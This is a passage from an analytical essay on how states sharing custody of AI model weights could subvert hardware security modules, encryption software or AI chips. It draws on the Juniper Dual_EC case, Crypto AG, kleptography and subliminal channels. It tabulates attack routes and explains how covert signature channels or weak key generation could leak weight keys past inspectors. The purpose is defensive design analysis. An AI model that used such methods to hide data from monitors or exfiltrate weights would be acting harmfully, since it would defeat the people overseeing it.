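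Juniper then built the altered code into its official releases. A valid signature would not have protected customers, because it would only have confirmed that the software came from Juniper.

Someone also added a hidden administrator password, apparently as a separate operation. CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* dates this to 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found that a version from April 2013 already contained the password.

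On 17 December 2015, Juniper announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code that could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic, but it did not explain how. Researchers compared the software before and after the repair and noticed that one long number, next to the constants of the P-256 curve, had changed. Two days after the announcement, ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) summarised their likely explanation, which was that Juniper had replaced the Q in the NSA's backdoor with its own, and somebody had later replaced Juniper's. The same post reports that the security company Fox-IT claimed to have found the hidden password within six hours. Anyone who found the password could use it, but only someone who knew the secret number behind the new Q could exploit the change to Q.

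Juniper's first repair restored its old Q. This shut out the intruder but would have let anyone who knew the old secret number back in. The company announced the removal of Dual_EC in 2016, after the press had reported the researchers' findings.

Twelve US federal agencies had run the vulnerable software, subcommittee chairman Will Hurd said at an April 2016 hearing, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Federal Cybersecurity Detection, Response, and Mitigation* (2017). Three of them, including the Treasury, took more than 50 days to repair all their devices. The Department of Homeland Security scanned internet-connected federal systems and found no attempts to use the flaws against civilian agencies, according to Nextgov's *Juniper Code Hack Remains a Whodunit* (2016). This is weak reassurance, because an attacker can decrypt recorded VPN traffic without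 contacting the firewall.

### Who asked for Dual_EC, and who changed it

Anyone can repeat the analysis of the firmware, but the evidence about the people behind the changes is much weaker. The best-supported claim is that a customer asked for Dual_EC. Juniper told congressional investigators this but would not name the customer. In 2016 it had called Dual_EC a "customer requirement" in a message to the security researcher Andy Isaacson, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020). Even this account is not first-hand, since Juniper said that nobody involved in the decision still worked there, according to SecurityWeek, and that it had never investigated why it adopted the algorithm.

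Isaacson and other researchers believe the customer was a US government agency, because only the United States is known to have insisted on Dual_EC elsewhere. This is plausible but remains an inference. In early 2021, members of Congress asked the NSA whether it had requested Dual_EC, the different points, or Extended Random in Juniper's products, according to Rep. Stephen Lynch's office. They also asked for a "lessons learned" report that NSA officials had mentioned to Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018. The NSA had since told Wyden's office that it could not find the report.

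There is moderate evidence that a state was behind the intrusion. Juniper Networks (2020) told Wyden in a letter that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" was believed to be responsible. Juniper had hired an outside firm to investigate and had exchanged information with the FBI, but it did not publish the findings. Reuters reported that Juniper had told Congress that a foreign government had converted the mechanism created by the NSA, but the letter to Wyden does not contain that claim.

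The case against China in particular is weak. Two unnamed people told Reuters that investigators had concluded the Chinese government was responsible, but would not describe the evidence. One unnamed person told CyberScoop that the attackers' methods also suggested China was responsible. China's foreign ministry called it irresponsible to make such accusations without conclusive evidence. In *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products*, Schneier (2020) complained of "unsubstantiated claims and innuendo" in the Reuters report.

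Nobody has proved that the intruder knew the secret number for the new Q. But it is hard to see why an intruder who didn't know it would secretly replace Q and leave the rest of the generator alone.

### Can a backdoor stay exclusive?

Intelligence services use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that they believe only they can exploit. Dual_EC fit this description well because its backdoor depends on a single secret number. Supporters argue that such access has helped the United States intercept terrorists' messages abroad, and a well-guarded secret number would keep other states out.

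The NSA had used a similar idea in Clipper, an encryption chip it introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted a copy of each key so the US government could recover it. Critics of such schemes have mostly worried that someone might steal the government's own keys.

The Juniper case partly supports the NSA's side of this argument. As far as anyone knows, no outsider stole or calculated the secret number for the NSA's Q or for Juniper's. Juniper also insisted in its letter to Wyden that Dual_EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. A commenter on Schneier's post, "Lorena," argued that an intruder with access to the source code could have weakened any generator. As evidence, she said that weaknesses in OpenSSL's generator had gone unnoticed for years.

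Dual_EC made it much easier for the intruder to weaken the firewalls' encryption once inside Juniper's network, though it did not help the intruder get in. Without it, the intruder would have had to make changes much like those of 2008 in several parts of the program and hide them from Juniper's engineers. Because Juniper had already made those changes, the intruder needed only a new constant and a new test answer. The OpenSSL example is also less convincing than it looks. In the best-known case, researchers eventually found a flaw in the version distributed with the Debian operating system by testing its output, but similar tests would not have revealed the new Q.

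To keep a backdoor exclusive, its owner must therefore protect the secret number and also prevent anyone from replacing the constant that goes with it. An agency can guard the number itself, but the constant is in the maker's source code, so its safety depends on the maker's network and employees. Building the constant into a chip's circuitry would make it harder to replace, but if the secret number then leaked, the owner could not change the constant without replacing the chips.

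The owner of a backdoor might also notice when it stops working. If the NSA had been using Juniper's original Q, it would have lost access to every firewall that received the altered software. Yet the intruder's Q stayed in place for more than three years. Perhaps nobody was using the original Q, or whoever was using it could not or would not warn Juniper. Former intelligence officials told Reuters that the NSA now has to weigh the possible damage before it seeks a backdoor and arrange for some kind of warning if an adversary manipulates it. A warning could shorten the period of exposure, but the adversary could still read traffic it had already recorded.

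In a custody body, one member's backdoor could therefore let in a state outside the group. Suppose that American HSMs contained a generator that only the NSA could predict, and an intruder replaced its constant before the members created the weight key. If one of these devices generated the whole key and released some of its other random output, the intruder could calculate the key without holding any key shares. The United States would lose its secret advantage, perhaps without knowing it, and its own models would be as exposed as everyone else's. It would therefore have a selfish reason to keep backdoors out of the devices it supplies and to let other members inspect them. Another member might tolerate an American backdoor because it trusts the United States with the model weights, but it would also be relying on the manufacturer to keep every other intelligence service out of its source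 code.

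## Finding the points where a member could subvert shared key custody

Before choosing any hardware, the members of a custody body should write down what one of them might try to do without the others' knowledge, and which devices would make it possible. They should consider friendly states too, since the NSA's targets among Crypto AG's customers included several NATO members.

### What an attacker could want

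An attacker would gain the most from a private copy of the weights. The attacker could run the model on its own computers for any purpose, and the other members could never take the copy back.

A member might instead want to use the key without a quorum, by getting the custody body's own system to decrypt the weights. It might do this to run the model for a purpose the others had refused. This does less lasting damage, because the others can stop it by replacing the devices and the key, as long as the decrypted weights never left the building.

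An attacker could also disable the key so that nobody else can use the model. Under Forethought's 6-of-9 rule, this takes four subverted devices, while theft takes six, because losing four key shares leaves only five. A higher quorum makes theft harder but sabotage easier. At 8 of 9, two failed devices would be enough to disable the key. A member that already had a private copy of the model would gain most from sabotage, because it would then have the only working copy.

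### What a subverted device could do at each stage

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes an HSM designed on the assumption that some of its chips are malicious. In its model, a malicious chip can leak the secrets it stores, produce bad random numbers, stop working on command, and cooperate with other malicious chips in the same system. The table applies these abilities to the life of a weight key.

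| Stage | To get a private copy | To use the key without a quorum | To make the key fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key generation | Create a key that the maker can calculate | Split the key with predictable numbers, so that one share reveals it | Hand out shares that do not fit together |
| Share storage | Leak the share in normal-looking output | Use the share without its owner's approval | Erase the share on a signal or a set date |
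| Decryption | Send the weight key to a chip the attacker controls | Show an official one request and carry out another | Return wrong results |
| Backup | Encrypt the backup so that the maker can open it too | Restore the key in a device that does not check for a quorum | Write a backup that nobody can restore |
| Update | Add a leak after the members have inspected the device | Remove the quorum check | Disable every device of one model at once |

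Key generation deserves the most attention. If one device creates the whole key, subverting it can defeat any quorum, however many members have to approve later. During storage, an attacker has to subvert the devices that hold six different shares. That protection is weaker if several members buy from the same maker.

At decryption, an official who presents a smart card to approve a one-day safety test sees a description of the request on a screen, not the instruction that the HSM carries out. A quorum of honest officials can therefore approve a request whose description is false.

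Backups tend to get less scrutiny than the main system, yet anyone who has a full backup has the key. Sabotage is also easiest to hide in a backup, because a useless one causes no trouble until the original device fails. To find out before then, the members would have to restore the key from time to time on a spare device.

An update can introduce any of the other problems into a device that was sound when the members accepted it. In the Juniper case, customers received the intruder's constant in an official release. But a body that refused all updates would be left with any flaws researchers later found in its devices.

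### Why the attacker also needs the encrypted weights

Crypto AG's customers sent much of their encrypted traffic by radio, so any country with good antennas could record it, but most countries did not know about the weakness in the cipher. With shared custody, the encrypted weights stay in a few data centres, so an attacker who learns the 32-byte weight key still needs a copy of the files to recover the weights.

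The state that hosts the storage is therefore in the best position to steal the model. It can copy the disks without sending anything over a monitored network, and it can use a security inspection or a court order as a pretext. Outsiders would need an insider or a break-in, but the size of the files would not delay them long, because a terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection.

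If every member stores the encrypted files, the host cannot cut the others off by deleting its copy or refusing access. But any member that obtains the key can then decrypt the weights, so their security depends entirely on the key. The members have to decide whether losing access or theft is the greater danger.

If the custody body encrypts its files again under a new key, any copies that someone has already taken still open with the old key. If the members discover a subverted device after three years, they should assume that every model it protected in that time is lost to whoever had both the files and the device's secret.

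The members should therefore record whether each state has the encrypted files, which members' shares are in devices its companies built, and whether its companies make the chips that run the model. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would host half of the data centres. Four of the ten HSM makers listed earlier and the designers of most leading AI chips are also based there.

### A 256-bit key made from a 40-bit number

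The simplest way to subvert key generation is to make the key less random than it looks. Yung's *Kleptography* lists a fixed random-number generator inside the device among the "simple attacks".

If an HSM generates a 256-bit weight key by hashing a random number of only 40 bits, there are at most 2⁴⁰ possible keys, about 1.1 trillion. An attacker who knows the method can compute each key and try it on the encrypted weights. At a billion trials a second, which a few graphics processors could manage, trying every key takes about 18 minutes, and finding the right one takes nine on average. The attacker needs no key shares for this, so the quorum offers no protection.

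The attacker also has to recognise the right key. Weight files usually begin with a header in a public format, so some of the first bytes are predictable. If 16 of them are known, the chance that any wrong key would also produce them is negligible. So the attacker needs only a tiny piece of the encrypted file to find the key, but needs the whole file to decrypt all the weights.

Even a member with no access to the files might be able to narrow the search. Many HSMs display a key check value, a short code that lets operators confirm that two devices contain the same key. Checking the 1.1 trillion candidates against a three-byte code would leave about 65,000.

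Like the rigged generators described earlier, this device would pass the usual statistical tests, because a good hash function leaves no patterns in its output. In *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) likewise argue that, for encryption in general, nobody can tell from the outside whether a scheme used uniformly random bits.

A buyer could catch this particular device by having it generate about 1.2 million keys. There would be an even chance that two were identical, which would essentially never happen with a sound generator. But a device that worked through its 40-bit numbers in order would pass this test, because it would not repeat a key until it had used them all. So would a device that generated good keys until it received the command to generate the real one.

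Hardware has also produced weak keys by accident. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2019) cites a flaw in cryptographic chips from the German company Infineon that left millions of electronic passports, laptops and security devices vulnerable. Owners of these chips were worse off than people who used ordinary software. A custody body that finds a weak key may therefore be unable to tell whether the maker sabotaged the device or made a mistake, much as Crypto AG's customers could not.

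A weak key has a drawback for the attacker, because anyone who works out the method can run the same search. The weakness also doesn't help the attacker if the members' devices create the key jointly and at least one device is honest. The attacker would then have to extract the shares from the devices.

### Covert channels and the missile silos

A device can give away a secret without sending any extra messages. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this while working on arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan the United States was considering in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos contained them.

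In the plan ScienceBlogs (2018) describes, trucks would keep moving 100 missiles among the silos, sometimes carrying only a dummy load. A sealed unit in each silo would detect whether a missile was present, and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets would authenticate the answer so that they could be sure the Americans had not forged it. The Americans could read each answer to check that it contained only "missile" or "no missile".

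Simmons noticed that this check was insufficient, because some authentication methods allow several valid codes for the same message, and the choice among them can carry information. The Americans would see a correct answer with a valid code, but the Soviets could also read a number from the choice of code. Ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 silos, and a list of the occupied silos would have made a surprise attack possible.

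The NSA reportedly accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the plan, apparently because of its cost. ScienceBlogs' only source for the story was Simmons, who wrote his account about 20 years later. One of the site's readers doubted that the missiles were Minutemen, but the mathematics does not depend on these historical details.

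Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, called this kind of covert channel a subliminal channel. It is hidden inside a signature or authentication code, and even an inspector who reads and verifies every message cannot detect it. He showed that under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the cryptography. Some signature methods could carry as much hidden information as open information. His most practical example used a signature method that another mathematician broke within a week of his presentation, but the idea also worked with other methods.

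An HSM that one member built and another hosts is in much the same position as the Soviet module in an American silo. It may sign log entries, status reports and approvals many times a day. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, points out that even a narrow channel can leak a cryptographic key. At ten bits per signature, a 256-bit key share would leak in 26 signatures. According to Simmons, by 1998 the most popular signature methods could hide a couple of hundred bits each, which would reduce the number of signatures needed to two. The attacker would only need to see the signatures, which a custody body might publish to show that it is working properly.

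Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, proposed a defence called an active warden. All messages from the device pass through the warden, which changes their random parts to remove any hidden information, while the recipient can still verify who sent them. He suggested that the host country could be the warden in treaty verification. In a custody body, another member's computer could be the warden for each HSM. Dauterman and colleagues applied a similar idea to the small security keys that people use to log in to websites. The user's browser helps make each signature, so a malicious security key cannot choose the random part alone. Logging in took 57 milliseconds on the security key instead of 23, so the protection need not add much delay.

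These defences cover only the content of the messages. A device could also send information through tiny delays between its answers, and Mavroudis and colleagues mention radio signals, sound and light as other channels. Dauterman and colleagues exclude timing from their security guarantee. A custody body would have to deal with such signals physically, for example by shielding the room and releasing the HSM's answers at fixed times.

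### Leaks that only the maker can read

Crypto AG's owners had to accept that other countries might exploit the company's weakened ciphers. From 1996, the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung studied how a manufacturer could avoid this risk. They called the field kleptography, the use of cryptography to steal secrets from cryptographic devices.

Their central definition describes a device with three properties. Its outputs look like those of an unaltered device to anyone who does not open it. The manufacturer can work out the user's secret from those outputs. Nobody else can do so, even after taking the device apart and reading its program, because it contains only a public key and the manufacturer keeps the matching private key. Dual_EC behaves much like this if someone knows the secret number behind Q.

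Young and Yung showed that such leaks are possible in several widely used systems, including RSA and the DSA signature method. They also built a working version for RSA key generation, which performed well compared with PGP, a popular encryption program of the time. A buyer therefore cannot rule out a leak by watching a sealed device's output. Taking the device apart may still reveal that something is wrong, since its program would contain calculations that an uncompromised device does not need. But the buyer could not recover the keys the device has already leaked, or prove who has the private key.

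The results don't measure how often anyone has done this. Bellare and colleagues wrote that some cryptographers had dismissed kleptography as far-fetched, a view they considered naive after the Snowden revelations of 2013. But they had no evidence that governments used the attacks they studied.

### Replacing the encryption algorithm

Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway studied attacks on the software or chip that encrypts data with a secret key. In a custody body, this would include whatever encrypts the weight files. In an algorithm-substitution attack, an attacker replaces the real encryption algorithm with one that also contains their own key, and the encrypted files still decrypt normally.

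The definition uses two tests. In the first, an examiner who knows the users' keys but not the attacker's key tries to tell altered encryption from genuine encryption. In the second, the attacker, who knows its own key but not the users' keys, tries to do the same. An attack succeeds if the examiner cannot tell the difference and the attacker can use the difference to learn the users' keys or data.

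The three cryptographers proved that such attacks work against a large class of common encryption methods that make random choices. In *Mass-surveillance without the State*, Bellare, Jaeger and Kane (2015) extended the proof to all randomised methods. Their attacks also keep nothing in the device's memory between messages, so an examiner has less to find.

Designers can prevent such attacks by removing the random choices from encryption. If the key, the data and the position in a sequence allow only one valid ciphertext, the device cannot hide anything in it, because any change would make decryption fail. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway proved that methods with this property resist substitution. *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* (Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering, 2015) objects that the proof severely limits the attacker through a harmless-looking assumption,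 which is roughly that altered ciphertexts always decrypt correctly. If an attacker accepts decryption failures too rare for anyone to notice, the guarantee no longer holds.

The proof also covers only one attack at a time. *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration* (Colombo and Vizár, 2025) notes that no earlier result dealt with an attacker who both replaces the algorithm and gets keys out by another route. A state that built the HSMs and hosted the data centre could try both.

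This attack is especially convenient for the weights. Encryption software normally divides a terabyte into many blocks and may give each a random starting value, which it stores beside the encrypted data. If the software hid the weight key in those values, the host could decrypt the weights using only the files. The custody body can prevent this by using an encryption method that makes no random choices and numbering the blocks in order. Two systems from different makers should then produce identical encrypted files from the same weights and key, and the members can compare them byte by byte.

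### The chips that run the model

AI chips can run the model only with decrypted weights, so the members' HSMs eventually have to send the chips the weight key. Attestation is supposed to prove beforehand that the chips are genuine and running the approved software.

The manufacturer puts a secret signing key, or the means to derive one, into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Before releasing the weight key, the HSM requests an attestation, which is a description of the chip's hardware and software signed by the chip. The HSM checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then encrypts the weight key so that only this chip can decrypt it.

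The members therefore have to trust the chip maker as well as the HSM makers. A chip maker that wanted the weights, or whose government ordered it to help, could issue a certificate for an imitation chip that saves the weight key. Even if all nine members used uncompromised HSMs and voted for an ordinary run of the model, their devices would send the key to the imitation chip. No quorum rule would prevent this, because the members did approve the run.

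Others may also be able to forge attestations. In 2025, university researchers extracted attestation keys from server processors by putting an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. They could then forge attestations that passed the normal checks. One team also used such keys to undermine the protection of AI workloads on Nvidia accelerators. This worked because a remote user's assurance depends partly on the processor that controls the accelerator. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attackers with physical access.

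That limit may be acceptable to a cloud customer, who mainly fears hackers and dishonest remote administrators. In a custody body, however, the state that hosts the data centre already has the encrypted weights and has physical access for as long as it wants. The sealed chip enclosures that Aarne and Petrie discuss are meant to close this gap, but they are still a proposal.

The members can reduce the risk by releasing the key only to specific chips that they have jointly inspected and installed, rather than to any chip with a valid certificate. An imitation chip elsewhere would then not receive the key, even if it produced a perfect attestation. The host could still tamper with the inspected chips, so the other members would need their own guards, cameras or seals in the building. They would still have to trust that the manufacturer had not built a leak into the chips.

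## Choosing suppliers when every maker belongs to some state

Every HSM maker is within the reach of some government. A custody body could equip all members with one member's product, buy from a neutral country, have each member use a device from its own industry, or have the members design a device together and publish the plans. These choices differ mainly in how many key shares a single government could reach through companies it can influence.

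### How many devices one state may influence

In a t-of-n scheme, anyone who controls t key shares can use the weight key. To keep the key secret from a state, the members must let that state influence at most t − 1 devices. They also need t working devices left if the state disables every device it can influence, so it must influence at most n − t. In a 3-of-5 scheme, both limits are 2. If three of the HSMs come from one country, that state could use the key or block its use, even if five different countries hold the five devices.

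| Quorum | Limit for secrecy (t − 1) | Limit for availability (n − t) | Limit that meets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 of 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The two limits add up to n − 1, so the smaller is at most half of that. If only two states supply the devices and each stays within the smaller limit, together they can equip at most n − 1 members, which leaves at least one without a device. A custody body therefore needs makers from at least three states, whatever quorum it chooses.

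A member's own share also counts towards its total, no matter who built the device, because the member can use that share. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a member that built the HSMs of two others already has the three shares it needs.

Under Forethought's 6-of-9 rule, a state may influence at most three devices. Suppose the United States, Germany and Canada, the three founding members with HSM makers, each supplied its own device and those of two other members. No state would exceed the limit, but any two of the three suppliers would have the six shares needed for a quorum.

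Alliances reduce the margin further. The Five Eyes countries would hold five of the nine shares themselves. If they cooperated, a single subverted device in Germany, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea would give them the sixth. Those four countries should therefore avoid American and Canadian HSMs and use German, French or Swiss ones, provided no Five Eyes country has influence over those makers.

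### Five brands with the same parts

The brand on a device identifies only its seller. A state can also subvert the device through its chip, firmware (built-in software), random-number generator or software libraries. ROCA, the Infineon flaw mentioned earlier, affected products from many brands through one shared library.

The members should therefore repeat the count for each of these parts, and then count every device in which a state supplied any of them. In this invented 3-of-5 scheme, the letters stand for the states that the parts come from:

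| Device | Brand | Chip | Firmware | Random-number generator | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B |
| 3 | C | B | C | C | A |
| 4 | D | D | D | D | D |
| 5 | E | E | E | E | D |

No state appears more than twice in any column, so each column passes when checked separately. But state A supplied at least one part in each of devices 1, 2 and 3, and three devices are enough to use the key or disable it. Replacing the library in device 3 with one from state C would solve the problem.

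Some parts matter for only one of the two limits. A rigged power supply can stop a device but could leak its key only with difficulty, so it counts almost entirely towards the availability limit. To apply either limit, the members need a full parts list from each maker that also names the suppliers' suppliers, and they should make this a condition of the contract.

The AI chips that run the model are a harder case because each receives the whole weight key. An attacker needs to subvert only one chip (t = 1), so the secrecy limit is zero. Buying AI chips from several countries would protect the members if one supplier cut them off, but it would also increase the number of states that could steal the weights.

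### What Swiss neutrality was worth

A neutral supplier has one clear advantage under the counting rule, because its government has no share in the custody body and so starts with a count of zero. The case of Crypto AG, a Swiss company, shows that a buyer can infer little else from neutrality.

According to Crypto Museum, Hagelin moved his business from Sweden to Switzerland partly because Swedish intelligence would not approve sales to countries such as Indonesia, Türkiye and Egypt, and Switzerland had fewer export restrictions. In 1953, a year after Crypto AG opened, he made an unwritten agreement that the United States could buy the company first if he ever sold it, and could reject any other buyer. At the same meeting he suggested that the NSA could design the cipher of the CX-52. The CIA later planned to buy the company for $2 million through a Swiss firm created for the purpose, while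 a second company, set up by a German businessman, appeared to be the owner. The plan failed, but if it had succeeded, a customer who looked into the new owners would have found no Americans.

The Swiss authorities did not protect foreign customers either. But Gretag, also Swiss, stayed outside the services' control until 1991 because it was profitable and its owner did not want to sell. A buyer in the 1980s would have done better to ask who owned each company and whether the owner needed money than to ask where the company was based.

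None of this is evidence against today's Swiss makers. A custody body can use them to stay within its limits, but it should investigate them as thoroughly as makers from member states.

### A device from each member's own industry

If every member built its own HSM, each could be confident in its own device, and no state would supply more than one. This fits the counting rule better than any other choice, but few countries could do it well. Some members without an HSM maker have a related industry. The Netherlands has NXP, a large maker of security chips for bank cards and passports, and South Korea has Samsung. New Zealand would have to import nearly everything, so its national device might be a locally made enclosure around a foreign chip.

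A new maker would also need customers. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that shutting the American chip designer Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. A custody body would buy perhaps a few dozen HSMs, far too few to have that effect. Unless the member's own government and banks also bought the device, its maker would have little income for testing and repairs.

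### Open designs and the chips that exist

With an open design, every member can examine the plans before a factory builds anything. Open security chips are already in production. In 2019, Google and several partners launched OpenTitan, a project run by the British non-profit company lowRISC. It publishes the full logic of a small chip that protects keys and checks a computer's software at startup. In February 2025, Google announced that the Taiwanese company Nuvoton had begun producing the chip.

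The Czech company Tropic Square has published much of the design of its security chip, TROPIC01. The Trezor Safe 7, a device for storing cryptocurrency keys that came out in late 2025, combines this chip with a conventional one from another maker. An attacker then has to defeat both chips, which is the same idea as a quorum, applied within a single device.

To turn either chip into an HSM, a custody body would have to add a tamper-resistant casing with sensors, and software for approvals and backups. It could take some of this from CrypTech, an international project that began after the Snowden disclosures, published plans for a complete HSM and built a prototype. The German company Nitrokey sells an HSM, the NetHSM, with published source code.

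Published plans describe the chip the factory was supposed to make, so the members would still have to check that the factory made that chip. Chip factories also often keep the details of some components confidential, even in an open design. Publication does not ensure that anyone removes a weakness, as Dual_EC showed.

Another drawback of a joint design is that every device contains the same mistakes. If one member slipped a weakness past the others, it would affect all n devices at once. An open device is therefore safer as one of three or more types in the scheme than as the only one. It would also take a long time to develop. OpenTitan took more than five years from launch to production, so a custody body that wanted to start sooner would have to begin with existing products.

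### What an ownership check should cover

Checking a supplier begins with its ultimate owners, the people or governments at the end of the chain of ownership. An official review can miss them, as a case from American export licensing shows. In 2026 the US Commerce Department approved a Chinese firm called New Matrix to assemble Nvidia chips into AI computers. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that The New York Times then visited the firm's listed address and found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. Chinese corporate records linked the owners to an investment fund that the US government had blacklisted in 2024.

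A check should also cover a company's former names. Aivres, a Californian computer maker and one of Nvidia's top-tier partners, used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. It changed its name after the United States blacklisted Inspur companies in China in March 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to US firms owned by Chinese companies*. C4ADS, a research group that specialises in public records such as corporate filings, found the connection.

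Both cases concern companies that buy or resell chips, but the methods would work for HSM makers too. These methods would not have worked on Crypto AG, whose owner appeared in no register. Switzerland has since converted most bearer shares into registered ones, though a front man can still hold registered shares for someone else. The custody body should therefore require a maker to name its ultimate owners in a signed declaration, and should reject any maker whose lawyers will not disclose them.

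A maker's ownership can change after the purchase, so the contract should require the maker to announce any sale of the company in advance and let the members respond by returning the devices or stopping updates. It should also require the maker to disclose any option to buy the company or veto over its sale. Such a right gave the United States a say in Crypto AG's future in 1953, 17 years before it owned any shares.

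The NSA and the ZfCh used outside advisory firms to get their designs into Crypto AG's machines. A modern HSM normally uses published ciphers, which leaves less room for this, but somebody still designs the random-number generator and the software that handles keys. The maker should also list everyone outside the company who designed, changed or recommended these parts, and say who paid them. The list should include requests from customers, since Juniper said it added Dual_EC because a customer required it.

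Finally, the members should read the conditions in the maker's export licence. A licence may let a government withhold repairs and spare parts, or require the maker to report where a device is and who uses it. It can also set the shipping route. For example, the United States requires Nvidia H200 chips assembled in Taiwan to pass through American territory on their way to China so that it can collect a 25% tariff. A custody body should not accept such a detour, because it would give the transit country unsupervised access to the devices.

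A foreign government can also set these conditions for a maker. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the Match Act, an American bill that would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China. The companies concerned include ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and both countries are on Forethought's list of founding members. If a state can restrict a foreign company's sales this way, the members should count that company among those the state can influence.

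### China's questions about the Nvidia H20

Governments already face the supplier problem with AI chips, which have far fewer makers. In mid-July 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip to China. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible backdoors. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely (TRT World, 2025). It named no expert and described no test of a chip, but it mentioned that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. The American proposals had therefore damaged trust in the hardware before any of them became law.

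Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Reber gave the company's reasoning in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and citing the flaws that researchers had found in the NSA's Clipper chip. He considered software that monitors a chip acceptable if the customer knows and consents, but considered a control wired into the chip a permanent flaw.

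The argument about hackers is sound, and the Juniper case supports it, but it is weak evidence about the H20 because a company that had built in a backdoor would also deny it, as Crypto AG did for decades. The Chinese claim is no stronger. The regulator may also have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips, and it does not appear to have published any findings since. A summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

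Both countries have continued to restrict this trade. The United States has approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). But China has been slow to let its companies buy them, and in August 2026 Nvidia said its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero.

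### Chips that report their location

The American proposals are meant to stop smuggling. The main one is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 and a House committee approved 42–0 in March 2026. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026) offered a version of it for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Within a year of passage, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a way to verify whether someone had illegally diverted an exported AI chip. This could be an on-site inspection, a periodic statement by a US company or another approved organisation that all the chips are accounted for, or a location check by ping.

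In a ping check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the number, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the signing key and using it on a nearer computer.

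Huizenga's text states that it does not direct the Secretary to require changes to the hardware, a kill switch, or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area, but this statement does not ban them. Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the act, plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect until somebody had verified it. Whoever issued the licences could then shut down a custody body's computers by refusing renewal.

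In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the claim.

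Nvidia's later decisions make his account more believable. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive faced questions in Congress about smuggling, the company said it would require specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. A read-only program with public source code runs on the customer's servers and sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. On the two newest generations of chips, the software also uses attestation to confirm that the chips are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. The company has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to providers that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

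This is consistent with Nvidia's 2025 denial, because the software is neither secret nor a kill switch. But Reber had defended such tools as optional and under the user's control, and for these customers the tool is no longer optional.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate's version of the defence bill included it, but the White House had not endorsed it as of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of them passing at up to 65%.

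Huizenga's version would apply to a custody body's AI chips outside the United States, but not to its AI chips inside the country or to the chips in its HSMs. Location checks require the computers that run the model to connect regularly to an outside server. The checks do not by themselves expose the weights, but each signed answer could contain a covert channel. The custody body should instead ask for on-site inspections, which the text also allows, and let members other than the United States accompany the inspectors.

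### When one member's hardware is good enough

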